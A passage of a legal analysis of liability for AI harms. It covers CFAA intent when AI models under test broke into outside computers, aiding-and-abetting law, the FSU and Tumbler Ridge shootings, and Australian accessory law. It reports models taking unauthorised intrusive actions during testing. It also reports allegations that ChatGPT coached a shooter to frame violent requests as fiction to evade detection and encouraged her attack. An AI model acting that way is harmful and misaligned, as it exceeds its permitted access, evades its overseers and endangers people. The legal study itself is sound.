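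Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see more scope for liability. They point to a CFAA offence that covers recklessly causing damage, and argue that it could be reckless to disable safeguards while leaving a capable model a route to the outside world. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The person must still have accessed the computer intentionally, so the provision does not solve the main problem of establishing intent.

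Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers. He wrote the program to enter other people's machines and released it deliberately, though he did not direct its later movements. His case is therefore closer to Coscia's than to those of the laboratories, which were trying to keep their models contained. Cohen and colleagues write that, as of August 2026, no court had decided how to measure intent under the CFAA when an AI system causes the intrusion.

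Mishcon de Reya suggests there may be a gap in UK legislation, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm should be a crime. Such an offence would fit these incidents much better than existing offences do, because liability would depend on the precautions people took rather than on whether they wanted the intrusion.

### Whether repetition changes the answer

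In the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, legal experts say that more frequent incidents would make it easier to argue that a laboratory could have foreseen a breach, which matters most for claims in negligence.

Whether repetition could also prove intent depends partly on how likely harm becomes over many runs. Anthropic's first review found intrusions in six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If a laboratory repeated that many runs, and each carried the same independent risk, it would expect six more intrusions, and the chance of none would be *e*⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. Someone who understood this and went ahead would be almost certain that a model would break into somebody's computer. An English court might call that oblique intent.

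The calculation is only an illustration. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation, so they were hardly independent, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of the problem. Adding many small risks together also raises the objections described earlier for harmful chatbot answers. An American prosecutor may also need to prove more than near-certainty, because Congress changed the mental element for access under the CFAA from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986.

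Repetition supports a finding of recklessness much more strongly. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, but a laboratory that now ran a similar exercise without checking the internet connection would be ignoring a risk it had good reason to take seriously.

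Intent would be easier to prove if somebody watched an intrusion and let it continue. If an engineer sees that a model has entered a real company's database and leaves it running to find out how far it can get, the engineer knows that the access is unauthorised and wants more of it. A court could then treat the model's later acts as the engineer's own, either under the innocent-agent rule or by regarding the model as a tool.

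Deliberately connecting a model to the internet is less conclusive evidence of intent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given it internet access. Giving the model that access does not show that the testers meant it to enter computers without permission.

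### What regulators have done

In June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order did not remove the need to prove intent.

American states have instead relied on consumer-protection law. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026) reports that they told the company to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it was able to control them.

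Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August under its law on deceptive trade practices. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena cites no federal law. The state asked about other intrusions by OpenAI's models and requested the names of people who had raised safety concerns. The answers could matter beyond consumer law because they may show who at OpenAI suspected a problem and when.

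The European Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models for negligent as well as intentional breaches, so the Commission would not need to prove that anyone meant a model to hack another company.

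The Commission would still have to show that the Act applies to models under test, which lawyers dispute (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December 2026, it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

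## Aiding and abetting in American law

Accessory liability, which American lawyers usually call aiding and abetting, makes a person liable for helping someone else commit a wrong. Prosecutors relied on it when they charged Jitesh Thakkar over software that a customer had used for spoofing. It matters to AI developers because a chatbot may help a user who is planning a crime. The developer did not commit the crime and almost certainly did not want it, so its liability depends on how much its product helped and what its staff knew at the time.

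### Criminal and civil elements

A federal statute punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a crime as if they had committed it themselves. Prosecutors must prove that somebody committed the crime, and that the defendant did something to further it, intending to help it succeed. Even slight help can be enough. The Supreme Court explained in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that the intent must extend to the whole crime. Someone who helps with a drug deal does not aid an armed drug deal unless they know about the gun early enough to back out.

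For civil claims, many courts follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under its rule, a person is liable if they know that someone else's conduct is a breach of duty and give "substantial assistance or encouragement" to it. The help must be more than trivial, but the helper need not want the wrong to happen.

The leading civil case is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived for five years with Bernard Welch, a burglar who melted down stolen gold and silver at their home. She typed his letters and kept accounts of his sales. During one burglary he killed a doctor, Michael Halberstam. Hamilton was not there and had not known about that burglary, but a federal appeals court held her liable for the death. She knew Welch was running some kind of criminal business, and violence was a foreseeable result of burgling houses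 at night.

Later courts took a three-part test from *Halberstam*. First, the person who received the help must have committed a wrong that caused injury. Second, the helper must have been generally aware, at the time, that they were playing a part in illegal activity. Third, the helper must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself. To decide whether the help was substantial, the *Halberstam* court considered the nature of the wrong, the amount and kind of help, whether the helper was present, the relationship between the two people, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

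### Is knowledge enough?

American judges have disagreed since the 1930s about whether a criminal accessory must want the crime to succeed. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Peoni sold counterfeit notes to a buyer, who resold them. Judge Learned Hand held that Peoni was not an accessory to the second buyer's possession, even if he expected a resale, because an accessory must "seek by his action to make it succeed". Two years later, in *Backun v. United States*, Judge John Parker took the opposite view. He reasoned that someone who sells a gun knowing that the buyer plans a murder can hardly escape conviction by showing that he only wanted the money.

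The Supreme Court usually quotes Hand, but the two views differ less than they seem to. Under *Rosemond*, a person who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of it has the necessary intent, whatever their private wishes. The Court expressly left open whether the same is true of a gun-shop owner who knows what a customer will do and does not care. A chatbot developer would be in a similar position if an employee had read a user's plans for a murder and left the account open to keep the subscription.

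State laws vary. The *Model Penal Code* requires the helper to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime, whereas in Washington State it is enough for the helper to know that the help will promote or facilitate it. New York has a separate, less serious offence of criminal facilitation for people who provide help while believing they are probably assisting a crime.

*People v. Lauria* (1967), a California case, shows how a court can infer purpose from knowledge. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court threw out a conspiracy charge because he did not charge those customers more, their calls were not an unusual share of his business, and an answering service has many lawful uses. The court suggested that knowledge alone might be enough if a supplier's goods were going to be used for a serious crime. On that reasoning,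 a developer would face more legal risk from knowing about a planned shooting than about a planned petty fraud.

### The Supreme Court's three recent decisions

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on an Istanbul nightclub in which a gunman killed 39 people on behalf of the Islamic State group (ISIS). Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that their recommendation algorithms had helped it find an audience.

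The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting means consciously, voluntarily and culpably taking part in another person's wrong. Help and knowledge can partly make up for each other, so a person who gives little help must have a more culpable state of mind, while a person who gives a great deal can be liable on weaker evidence of intent. The platforms had given ISIS the same service as everyone else, and their algorithms matched content to users in the same way whatever the subject. The families did not allege that the gunman had used any of the platforms or that ISIS had used them to plan the attack.

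The Court left open the possibility that a company could be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group amounted to aiding a foreseeable attack.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute shields manufacturers from most claims over crimes committed with their guns, but makes an exception for those that knowingly break laws on gun sales. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the manufacturers had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew were selling to traffickers.

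The Court unanimously disagreed. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the manufacturers had assisted. A claim about wrongdoing across a whole market needed evidence of similarly pervasive and deliberate help, and Mexico had mostly alleged that the manufacturers failed to police their dealers. Mere indifference to crime is not aiding and abetting, which requires trying to make the crime succeed. Justice Kagan contrasted these allegations with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could have used in his practice, and encouraged him to buy more with discounts for large orders.

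*Cox v. Sony* (2026) concerned contributory infringement, the copyright equivalent of accessory liability. Music companies sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices over about two years, each reporting that a particular connection had been used to share music illegally. In that time, Cox cut off 32 customers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court set the award aside but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, reasoning that Cox had supplied a service to people it knew would use it to infringe.

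The Supreme Court reversed that finding in March 2026. It held that a provider is liable only if it intends customers to use its service for infringement, which can be proved only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, including ordinary aiding and abetting.

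The table compares these decisions with the earlier cases.

| Case | Help | What the defendant knew | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Halberstam* | Years of typing and bookkeeping for one burglar | He was running a criminal business | Yes |
| *Direct Sales* | Huge, discounted sales of morphine to one doctor | The quantities made no sense for a lawful practice | Yes (conspiracy) |
| *Lauria* | An ordinary answering service | Some customers were prostitutes | No |
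| *Taamneh* | The same platforms that everyone used | ISIS was among the users | No |
| *Smith & Wesson* | Ordinary sales through the supply chain | Some dealers were selling illegally | No |
| *Cox* | Ordinary internet access | Which connections had repeatedly been reported | No |

These cases strongly favour the provider of a general service that knows only that some users do wrong. A developer's statistical knowledge that somebody will almost certainly misuse its model would not make it an accessory to each crime. *Cox* goes further, because the company knew which accounts were suspect and kept serving most of them. But *Cox* interprets copyright law, and *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* interpret federal statutes. State courts deciding ordinary injury claims may find all three persuasive but do not have to follow them.

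They also offer little protection to a developer whose product is built for crime. If a company trained a model to write fraudulent e-mails and advertised it on criminal forums, it would be encouraging fraud and selling a tool designed for it.

### Does it matter that a model answers each user individually?

Lawyers for shooting victims can point out that the platforms in *Taamneh* carried messages ISIS had written, whereas ChatGPT writes new text in response to one person's request and can adapt its advice as that person explains more. Under the *Halberstam* factors, this is more direct help. It may also count as encouragement if the chatbot praises what the user proposes to do.

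The difference helps them less in proving knowledge. In the older cases, individual service was incriminating largely because the supplier learned of the customer's plan while providing it. A gunsmith who adapts a rifle for a customer's planned murder has heard about the murder. A chatbot can adapt its help to a user's plan without any human hearing about it. Individual answers therefore strengthen the evidence of assistance but not the evidence of knowledge. Under *Taamneh*, strong help can make up for weaker evidence of a culpable state of mind, but not for its complete absence.

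*Cox*'s reference to a "tailored" service does not close that gap either, because the Court was describing a service designed as a whole for infringement. ChatGPT tailors each answer to its user, but most users ask for help with lawful things.

The closest precedent for written advice may be *Rice v. Paladin* (1997). A contract killer who murdered three people had followed a manual called *Hit Man*. The publisher argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred a claim by the victims' families. A federal appeals court allowed the claim to proceed, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book to plan murders. This was an unusual concession, and an AI developer is unlikely to make it. The case suggests that free speech is not an absolute defence to aiding and abetting, and that the publisher's intention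 mattered a great deal.

OpenAI now argues in lawsuits over two shootings that the First Amendment should protect conversations with chatbots in the same way as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. A year later, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, whom Uthmeier identified as the gunman. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

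Uthmeier alleged that ChatGPT had advised the gunman on weapons and ammunition, and on when and where he would find the most people on campus. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can help a criminal by repeating public information, just as a shopkeeper can by selling an ordinary kitchen knife.

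Florida's law of principals treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as if they had committed it, if somebody commits or attempts the crime. Uthmeier's announcement described this rule but did not mention the mental state it requires. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, the helper must have consciously intended the crime to be done, and must have done or said something that was intended to help and did help. Because Florida requires purpose, carelessness in designing ChatGPT would not be enough to convict OpenAI of murder.

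The comparison with a human being also leaves out most of what a prosecutor would need to prove. A librarian who answered a stranger's questions about ammunition and the busiest time on campus would be guilty of murder only if the librarian understood the plan and meant to help. Prosecutors would need to show that somebody at OpenAI had that understanding and intent.

The state's subpoena fits that task fairly well. It covered OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others, its policies on reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and the employees who worked on ChatGPT. These records could show who was responsible for dangerous conversations, but would be much less likely to show that anyone knew about this one.

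By early December 2026, Florida had not announced criminal charges against OpenAI. The state had filed a civil case on 1 June, and in September it asked the court to stop the company from developing AI (The News Service of Florida, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). Uthmeier also said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (The News Service of Florida, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). His proposal suggests some doubt about whether the existing law of principals covers OpenAI's conduct.

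Victims have brought their own civil claims. A survivor of the FSU shooting sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In another federal case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her claim, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man who died in the attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

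OpenAI's statement that it "could not have known" combines two points. The first is that no employee had read the conversations. If so, nobody at OpenAI had actual knowledge of the plan, which is a strong answer to a claim of aiding and abetting. The second is that even an attentive reader would not have recognised the danger. Whether that is true depends on what the gunman wrote. The second point matters more in negligence, where a court can ask whether OpenAI should have had a better way of noticing the danger.

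### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and half-brother at home and six people at a secondary school, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI has admitted the main facts about the ban. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it. They considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. It later relaxed its criteria, and O'Leary accepted that it would report the same account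 under the new ones.

That admission damages OpenAI's reputation but is less useful as evidence of knowledge. OpenAI now thinks such conversations should be reported, but that doesn't show that anyone in June 2025 believed an attack was coming. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also apologised for not alerting the police.

The parties dispute what the reviewers believed. The claimants allege that two employees thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, McIntyre reports. Plaintiffs in lawsuits filed in September also allege that officials responsible for public relations, including chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI accepts that it considered telling the police, as the Vancouver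 Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reported, but says the account did not meet its threshold.

The conversations became public in December, after a federal judge ordered their release in the lawsuits (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). One claimant, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, quotes them at length in a 90-page amended complaint. *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026) describes Van Rootselaar's requests in December 2024 for stories about torturing and killing fictional characters. By May 2025, she was discussing a hypothetical attack on a shopping mall in Edmonton. ChatGPT refused and said it was ending the conversation, but after she persisted it produced 67 more replies in the same thread,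 some of which discussed crowd sizes and how the police might respond.

The most serious allegations concern a second account, which Van Rootselaar used after the ban. According to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), the complaint alleges that she told ChatGPT why she had lost the first account, and that ChatGPT then advised her to present violent requests as fiction to avoid detection. Over the following months, it allegedly helped her fix a part for her gun and told her that she would be "infamous" if she killed enough people. On the day of the attack, it allegedly answered a question about the timing of school shootings.

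Victims, families, the British Columbia government and the local school district have filed 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, and many also accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooting. As of 8 December 2026, no court had ruled on whether any of these accusations was true. The order releasing the conversations established only that the public could see them.

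### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the shooting happened and most of the witnesses live, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The individual claimants replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 claims, arguing that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers and that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police.

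OpenAI also defended ChatGPT's behavior, saying it had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company accused the claimants of quoting the conversations selectively. It added that Van Rootselaar had complained about updates in autumn 2025 that made ChatGPT more cautious, and that her use of it then fell by more than 90%.

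The refusal figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests she made. If she made 3,000, ChatGPT refused 60% of them, but if she made 20,000, it refused only 9%. A count of refusals also leaves out what the other answers contained. In the Edmonton conversation, 67 further replies followed one refusal, and a single useful answer may help an attacker even if a hundred other requests are refused. The fall in use is also inconclusive, because the most harmful answers could have come after it.

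The refusals are better evidence about OpenAI's purpose. A company that trains its chatbot to reject violent requests and direct users to professional help is plainly not trying to make attacks succeed, even if the training often fails. But the number of refusals could hurt OpenAI on the question of knowledge. If ChatGPT refused one person 1,800 times, the claimants can argue that the company's systems contained ample warning about her and that someone should have looked. Unless employees saw the refusals, though, this argument is only about what OpenAI should have known.

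The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of employees who cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. But people did review the first Tumbler Ridge account, so the earlier puzzle about automated flags that nobody reads does not arise there.

### Aiding an attack and failing to warn of one

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar prepare, and that OpenAI's staff knew she was dangerous and did not tell the police. These two allegations depend on different legal rules, though news reports often treat them as one.

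Aiding and abetting normally requires an act. In *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, the Supreme Court treated a failure to stop other people's crimes as weak support for accessory liability unless the defendant had a separate duty to intervene. A neighbour who hears a man planning a murder and does nothing has behaved terribly, but usually has not aided the murder. An employee's failure to call the police could still help show purpose if the employee kept quiet because they wanted the attack to happen.

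A claim for failing to warn does not require purpose or depend on whether ChatGPT gave useful advice. It would be just as strong if Van Rootselaar had only written about her plans and ChatGPT had refused every request. The hard question is whether OpenAI had a duty to act, since American law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from a third person.

The main exception in California comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that the special relationship between therapist and patient created a duty to take reasonable steps to protect her.

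Stacey argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the duty concerns a serious threat against a readily identifiable person. The second point may be harder for the claimants to answer. Therapists who hear a threat against a particular person know whom to warn, whereas the conversations that OpenAI banned reportedly described scenarios of gun violence, and the places discussed in May were in Edmonton and Calgary. But calling the police requires less certainty about who the victim is than warning the victim does. The complaint also alleges that Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge.

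Knowledge therefore matters to both claims. In aiding and abetting, it is part of what makes the help wrongful, whereas in a failure to warn it may create the duty. For that duty, a court could find it enough that the reviewers ought to have recognised the threat, even if they did not.

### Applying the elements to both shootings

The table sets out the position on each element of aiding and abetting as of 8 December 2026.

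| Element | Florida State University | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody committed the wrong | A gunman killed two people | Van Rootselaar killed eight people |
| The defendant helped | Alleged advice on weapons, timing and location; OpenAI says it was public information | Alleged advice on weapons and avoiding detection, and alleged encouragement; OpenAI points to its refusals |
| Staff knew of the danger before the attack | No indication that any employee had read the conversations | Employees had read conversations on the first account; what they concluded is disputed |
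| The defendant wanted the attack to succeed | No evidence | No evidence |

The first element is straightforward in both cases. The Tumbler Ridge claimants have the more detailed allegations on the second. Help that lasts for months and responds to the user's particular difficulties looks more like Hamilton's bookkeeping than a platform hosting a video. The Florida claims are weaker on that element if ChatGPT gave only facts that the gunman could have found in minutes, although help need not be indispensable to count.

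The Tumbler Ridge case is the only one in which staff reviewed the user's conversations before the attack. For the aiding and abetting claim in Florida, there is therefore no obvious person whose knowledge could make OpenAI an accessory. The claimants might point to engineers who knew that ChatGPT sometimes answers dangerous questions, but general knowledge of that kind was not enough in *Taamneh*.

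Even at Tumbler Ridge, the knowledge and the help may not have overlapped. ChatGPT was answering Van Rootselaar before June 2025, but the reviewers had not yet seen her account, and OpenAI closed it once they had. Any later help came through her second account, and O'Leary wrote that the company found it only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. If that is right, nobody at OpenAI knew about that help while ChatGPT was giving it.

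The claimants could answer that the reviewers already knew enough about the person, and that OpenAI knew banned users often come back. OpenAI had a system for catching them, but it failed in this case. *Halberstam* gives the claimants some support, since Hamilton did not know about the particular burglary in which Welch killed someone. But she knew that she was still working for Welch. OpenAI is also in a better position than Cox in one respect, because Cox went on serving most of the customers it had been warned about.

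Purpose is the hardest element to prove in either case. The Tumbler Ridge complaint alleges that OpenAI's leaders refused to call the police because handing over the conversations would have exposed the company to enormous liability. If true, this would be a disgraceful reason, and it could matter a great deal to a jury considering negligence or punitive damages. But it would show only that they wanted to protect OpenAI, and Hand's test for criminal liability requires that they wanted Van Rootselaar to succeed.

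ABC News reports that American prosecutors have charged a woman from Washington State with conspiracy over the same attack. She allegedly advised Van Rootselaar over several months and agreed to livestream the shooting. Prosecutors say she also agreed not to call the police, even after learning about the killings at the house. If they can prove this, her silence was part of a plan she had joined. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, are accused of making a bad decision about a user they had already banned.

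The civil claim could survive without proof of purpose, since the *Restatement* requires only knowledge and substantial help. But California courts generally require actual knowledge of the specific wrong the defendant assisted. The reviewers in June 2025 could hardly have known about a school attack in February 2026 unless she had already described it. The claimants would have a much stronger case if internal records showed that an employee had found the second account before the attack, recognised its owner and left it open.

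## Being knowingly concerned in another's breach

Many Australian and British statutes make a person liable for being "knowingly concerned" in someone else's breach. The phrase covers accessories to breaches of consumer, company and financial law, many of which are not crimes. It could apply to an AI developer whose customer uses a model to mislead or exploit people.

### Who can be liable

Under the Australian Consumer Law, a court can penalise anyone who was "in any way, directly or indirectly, knowingly concerned in, or party to" a breach of many of its rules, including the ban on unconscionable conduct. *Knowingly concerned in*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, describes this as perhaps the broadest form of accessory liability under statute. The law also uses these words to define who was "involved" in a breach. Anyone involved may have to compensate the victims or obey an injunction, and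 a court can ban some of them from managing companies. The Corporations Act 2001 has an equivalent definition, which the Federal Court of Australia interprets using the same case law.

The accessory can be an executive, a parent company or an outside business. The law firm McCabes gives the example of a company director whose breach of duty benefits a third party. The third party may then be liable too.

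In the UK, section 382 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* allows a court to order restitution from anyone who was knowingly concerned in a breach of a relevant requirement. Stephenson Harwood's *When may an individual be liable to make restitution for regulatory breaches* (2023) explains that the person must have profited from the breach or others must have lost out from it. According to a Court of Appeal judgment published by The National Archives, a judge in 2005 ordered a man named Martin and a firm to pay £101,391 for distribution to investors because they had been knowingly concerned in another man's breach of an earlier statute.

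These statutes go further than the English law of civil wrongs. In *CBS Songs* (1988), the House of Lords held that the sellers of twin-deck tape recorders were not liable when customers used them to copy music illegally. Cooper (2017) explains in *Liability for Assisting Torts* that an accessory in English law must instigate the wrong or share a common design with the wrongdoer, so knowingly helping is not enough. Australian courts have not settled the point.

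### Knowing the facts but not the law

The main modern authority is the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), which builds on two of the court's 1985 decisions.

In *Giorgianni v The Queen*, a truck's brakes failed and the crash killed or injured several people. Prosecutors charged the driver's employer, Giorgianni, as an accessory to dangerous driving. The trial judge told the jury it could convict him if he "knew or ought to have known" about the defect. The High Court quashed the conviction. It held that an accessory must actually know the essential facts of the offence or be wilfully blind to them, and that negligence or recklessness is not enough.

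Giorgianni did not need to foresee the deaths, which were a consequence of the driving. But three of the five judges held that knowing the brakes were "probably (or possibly) defective" would not be enough. This appears stricter than the *Model Penal Code*, which treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it.

In *Yorke v Lucas*, the court applied the same principle to consumer law. A company acting for the seller of a business gave a buyer the wrong figure for the business's weekly turnover. The company was in breach for misleading conduct even though it acted innocently, because that breach has no mental element. Its managing director, Lucas, had passed on the figure himself but had no reason to doubt it. He was not liable as an accessory because he did not know that the figure was false, which was an essential fact.

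An accessory who knows the essential facts can be liable without knowing that they amount to a breach. In *Rural Press v ACCC* (2003), two newspaper managers argued that they had not known their arrangement would substantially lessen competition in a market, which was the statutory test. The High Court replied that only "a handful of lawyers think or speak in that fashion". It was enough that the managers knew two newspapers were competing and intended to stop the competition.

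English law may require more. *FCA v Ferreira* (2022) concerned unlawful promotion of investments. The ban on such promotion has many exemptions, and Stylianou (2022) reports that the Court of Appeal required proof that the defendant knew a potentially relevant exemption did not apply. Professional Paraplanner reports that the judge in the earlier case of *FCA v Skinner* had treated a defendant's knowledge of exemptions as irrelevant.

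### Captain Cook College

Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered online diplomas costing between about A$13,000 and A$20,000. The Australian government paid the fees, and each student owed the government that amount plus a 20% loan fee. Students incurred the debt in stages, on "census dates" two weeks into each unit, even if they had never logged in. Sales agents found most of the students and earned commission when a student passed a census date. Some agents enrolled people who did not understand the debt or could not do the course.

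The college had two safeguards. About 48 hours after an application, an employee telephoned the applicant, without the agent present, to check that they understood the debt and were suitable for the course. The college also withdrew students before the first census date if they had not logged in and nobody could reach them. But enrolments fell, and agents complained that the process was too difficult. On 7 September 2015, the college stopped withdrawing absent students and let agents start the telephone check themselves, with the applicant beside them.

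| | Ten months before the change | Three months after it |
|---|---|---|
| Course enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 61% | 82% |
| Share of those with no login | 28% | 87% |
| Share of those with no completed unit | 82% | 99% |
| Fees claimed where the student never logged in | A$2.0 million | A$46.1 million |

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the consumer regulator, sued the college, its parent company Site, and Site's chief operating officer, Blake Wills. It also sued the college's chief executive, who admitted the allegations shortly before the trial. In August 2024, all seven High Court judges held that the college had acted unconscionably and that Wills had been knowingly concerned in that conduct.

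### How the regulator proved what Wills knew

Wills had not designed the changes, and he chose not to give evidence. The ACCC relied largely on minutes, reports and e-mails.

The most damaging evidence concerned Sero, a company that ran a similar online campus for the college. In December 2014 and February 2015, Wills attended meetings about an audit which found that about 85% of Sero's students had passed a census date without ever logging in. The college's chief executive explained that Sero did not withdraw absent students, and that the college's own checks would have stopped those students. So nine months before the college removed its checks, Wills had learned what happened without them.

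In June 2015, he circulated a parliamentary report on aggressive marketing by agents. In August, he received papers describing both changes and their purpose, which was to increase revenue. He then chaired a meeting where everyone expected the changes to go ahead. The trial judge rejected his lawyers' suggestion that receiving an e-mail did not prove he had read it. The courts also inferred from his silence that his evidence would not have helped him, which a criminal court would be much more reluctant to do.

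A lower appeal court had held that Wills did not fully appreciate the importance of the safeguards until he became the college's acting chief executive on 20 November 2015. The High Court dated his knowledge to 7 September. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot wrote that he did not need to know the "full consequences of the changes", such as how many unsuitable students would enrol.

Wills also argued that he could be liable only if he knew the college's conduct was exploitative or otherwise against conscience. All the judges rejected this, for somewhat different reasons. Gageler and Jagot distinguished the matters that make up a breach from the character the law gives them. Edelman reasoned that an accessory must intend to take part in the essence of the wrong, and that this intention requires knowledge. On his approach, an employer who merely notices odd wiring on a truck's brakes is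 not an accessory to dangerous driving, but one who believes the wiring creates a real risk to the public and still sends the truck out is an accessory, even if he would not call it "dangerous".

Justice Beech-Jones focused on what the breach consisted of in the particular case, so if the case against the main wrongdoer depends on what it knew or intended, the accessory must share that state of mind. Justice Steward alone insisted that unconscionable conduct involves serious moral wrongdoing, but he agreed that Wills did not have to recognise it as such.

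### The college's system as evidence of intent

The college argued that it had never intended its agents to misbehave. Justice Gordon answered this with Bant's theory of systems intentionality, under which a company's systems reveal its intentions. The college had removed the safeguards to make more money, knowing that they protected students, so she inferred that it meant to profit at the expense of unsuitable students. Her examples of evidence about a system include audit results, patterns of harm to customers and the default settings of automated programs.

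Justice Edelman also adopted the theory and accepted that a company can intend a result that no individual in it intended. He said a company can be responsible for automated processes if they are part of a system built with the authority of its senior people. In his view, the college intended more unsuitable enrolments as a means of making a profit.

Gageler and Jagot reached the same result without the theory. They saw a real difference between wanting agents to misbehave and profiting from students whom agents had misled, but held that profiting could be unconscionable even without intending the misconduct. Other judges endorsed parts of Justice Gordon's reasoning without discussing the theory, so later courts may disagree about how much authority the theory has.

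The theory helped establish the college's state of mind, but the case against Wills depended on what he personally knew. A statutory rule then attributed his knowledge to Site, which made the company liable.

### A lender and its credit model

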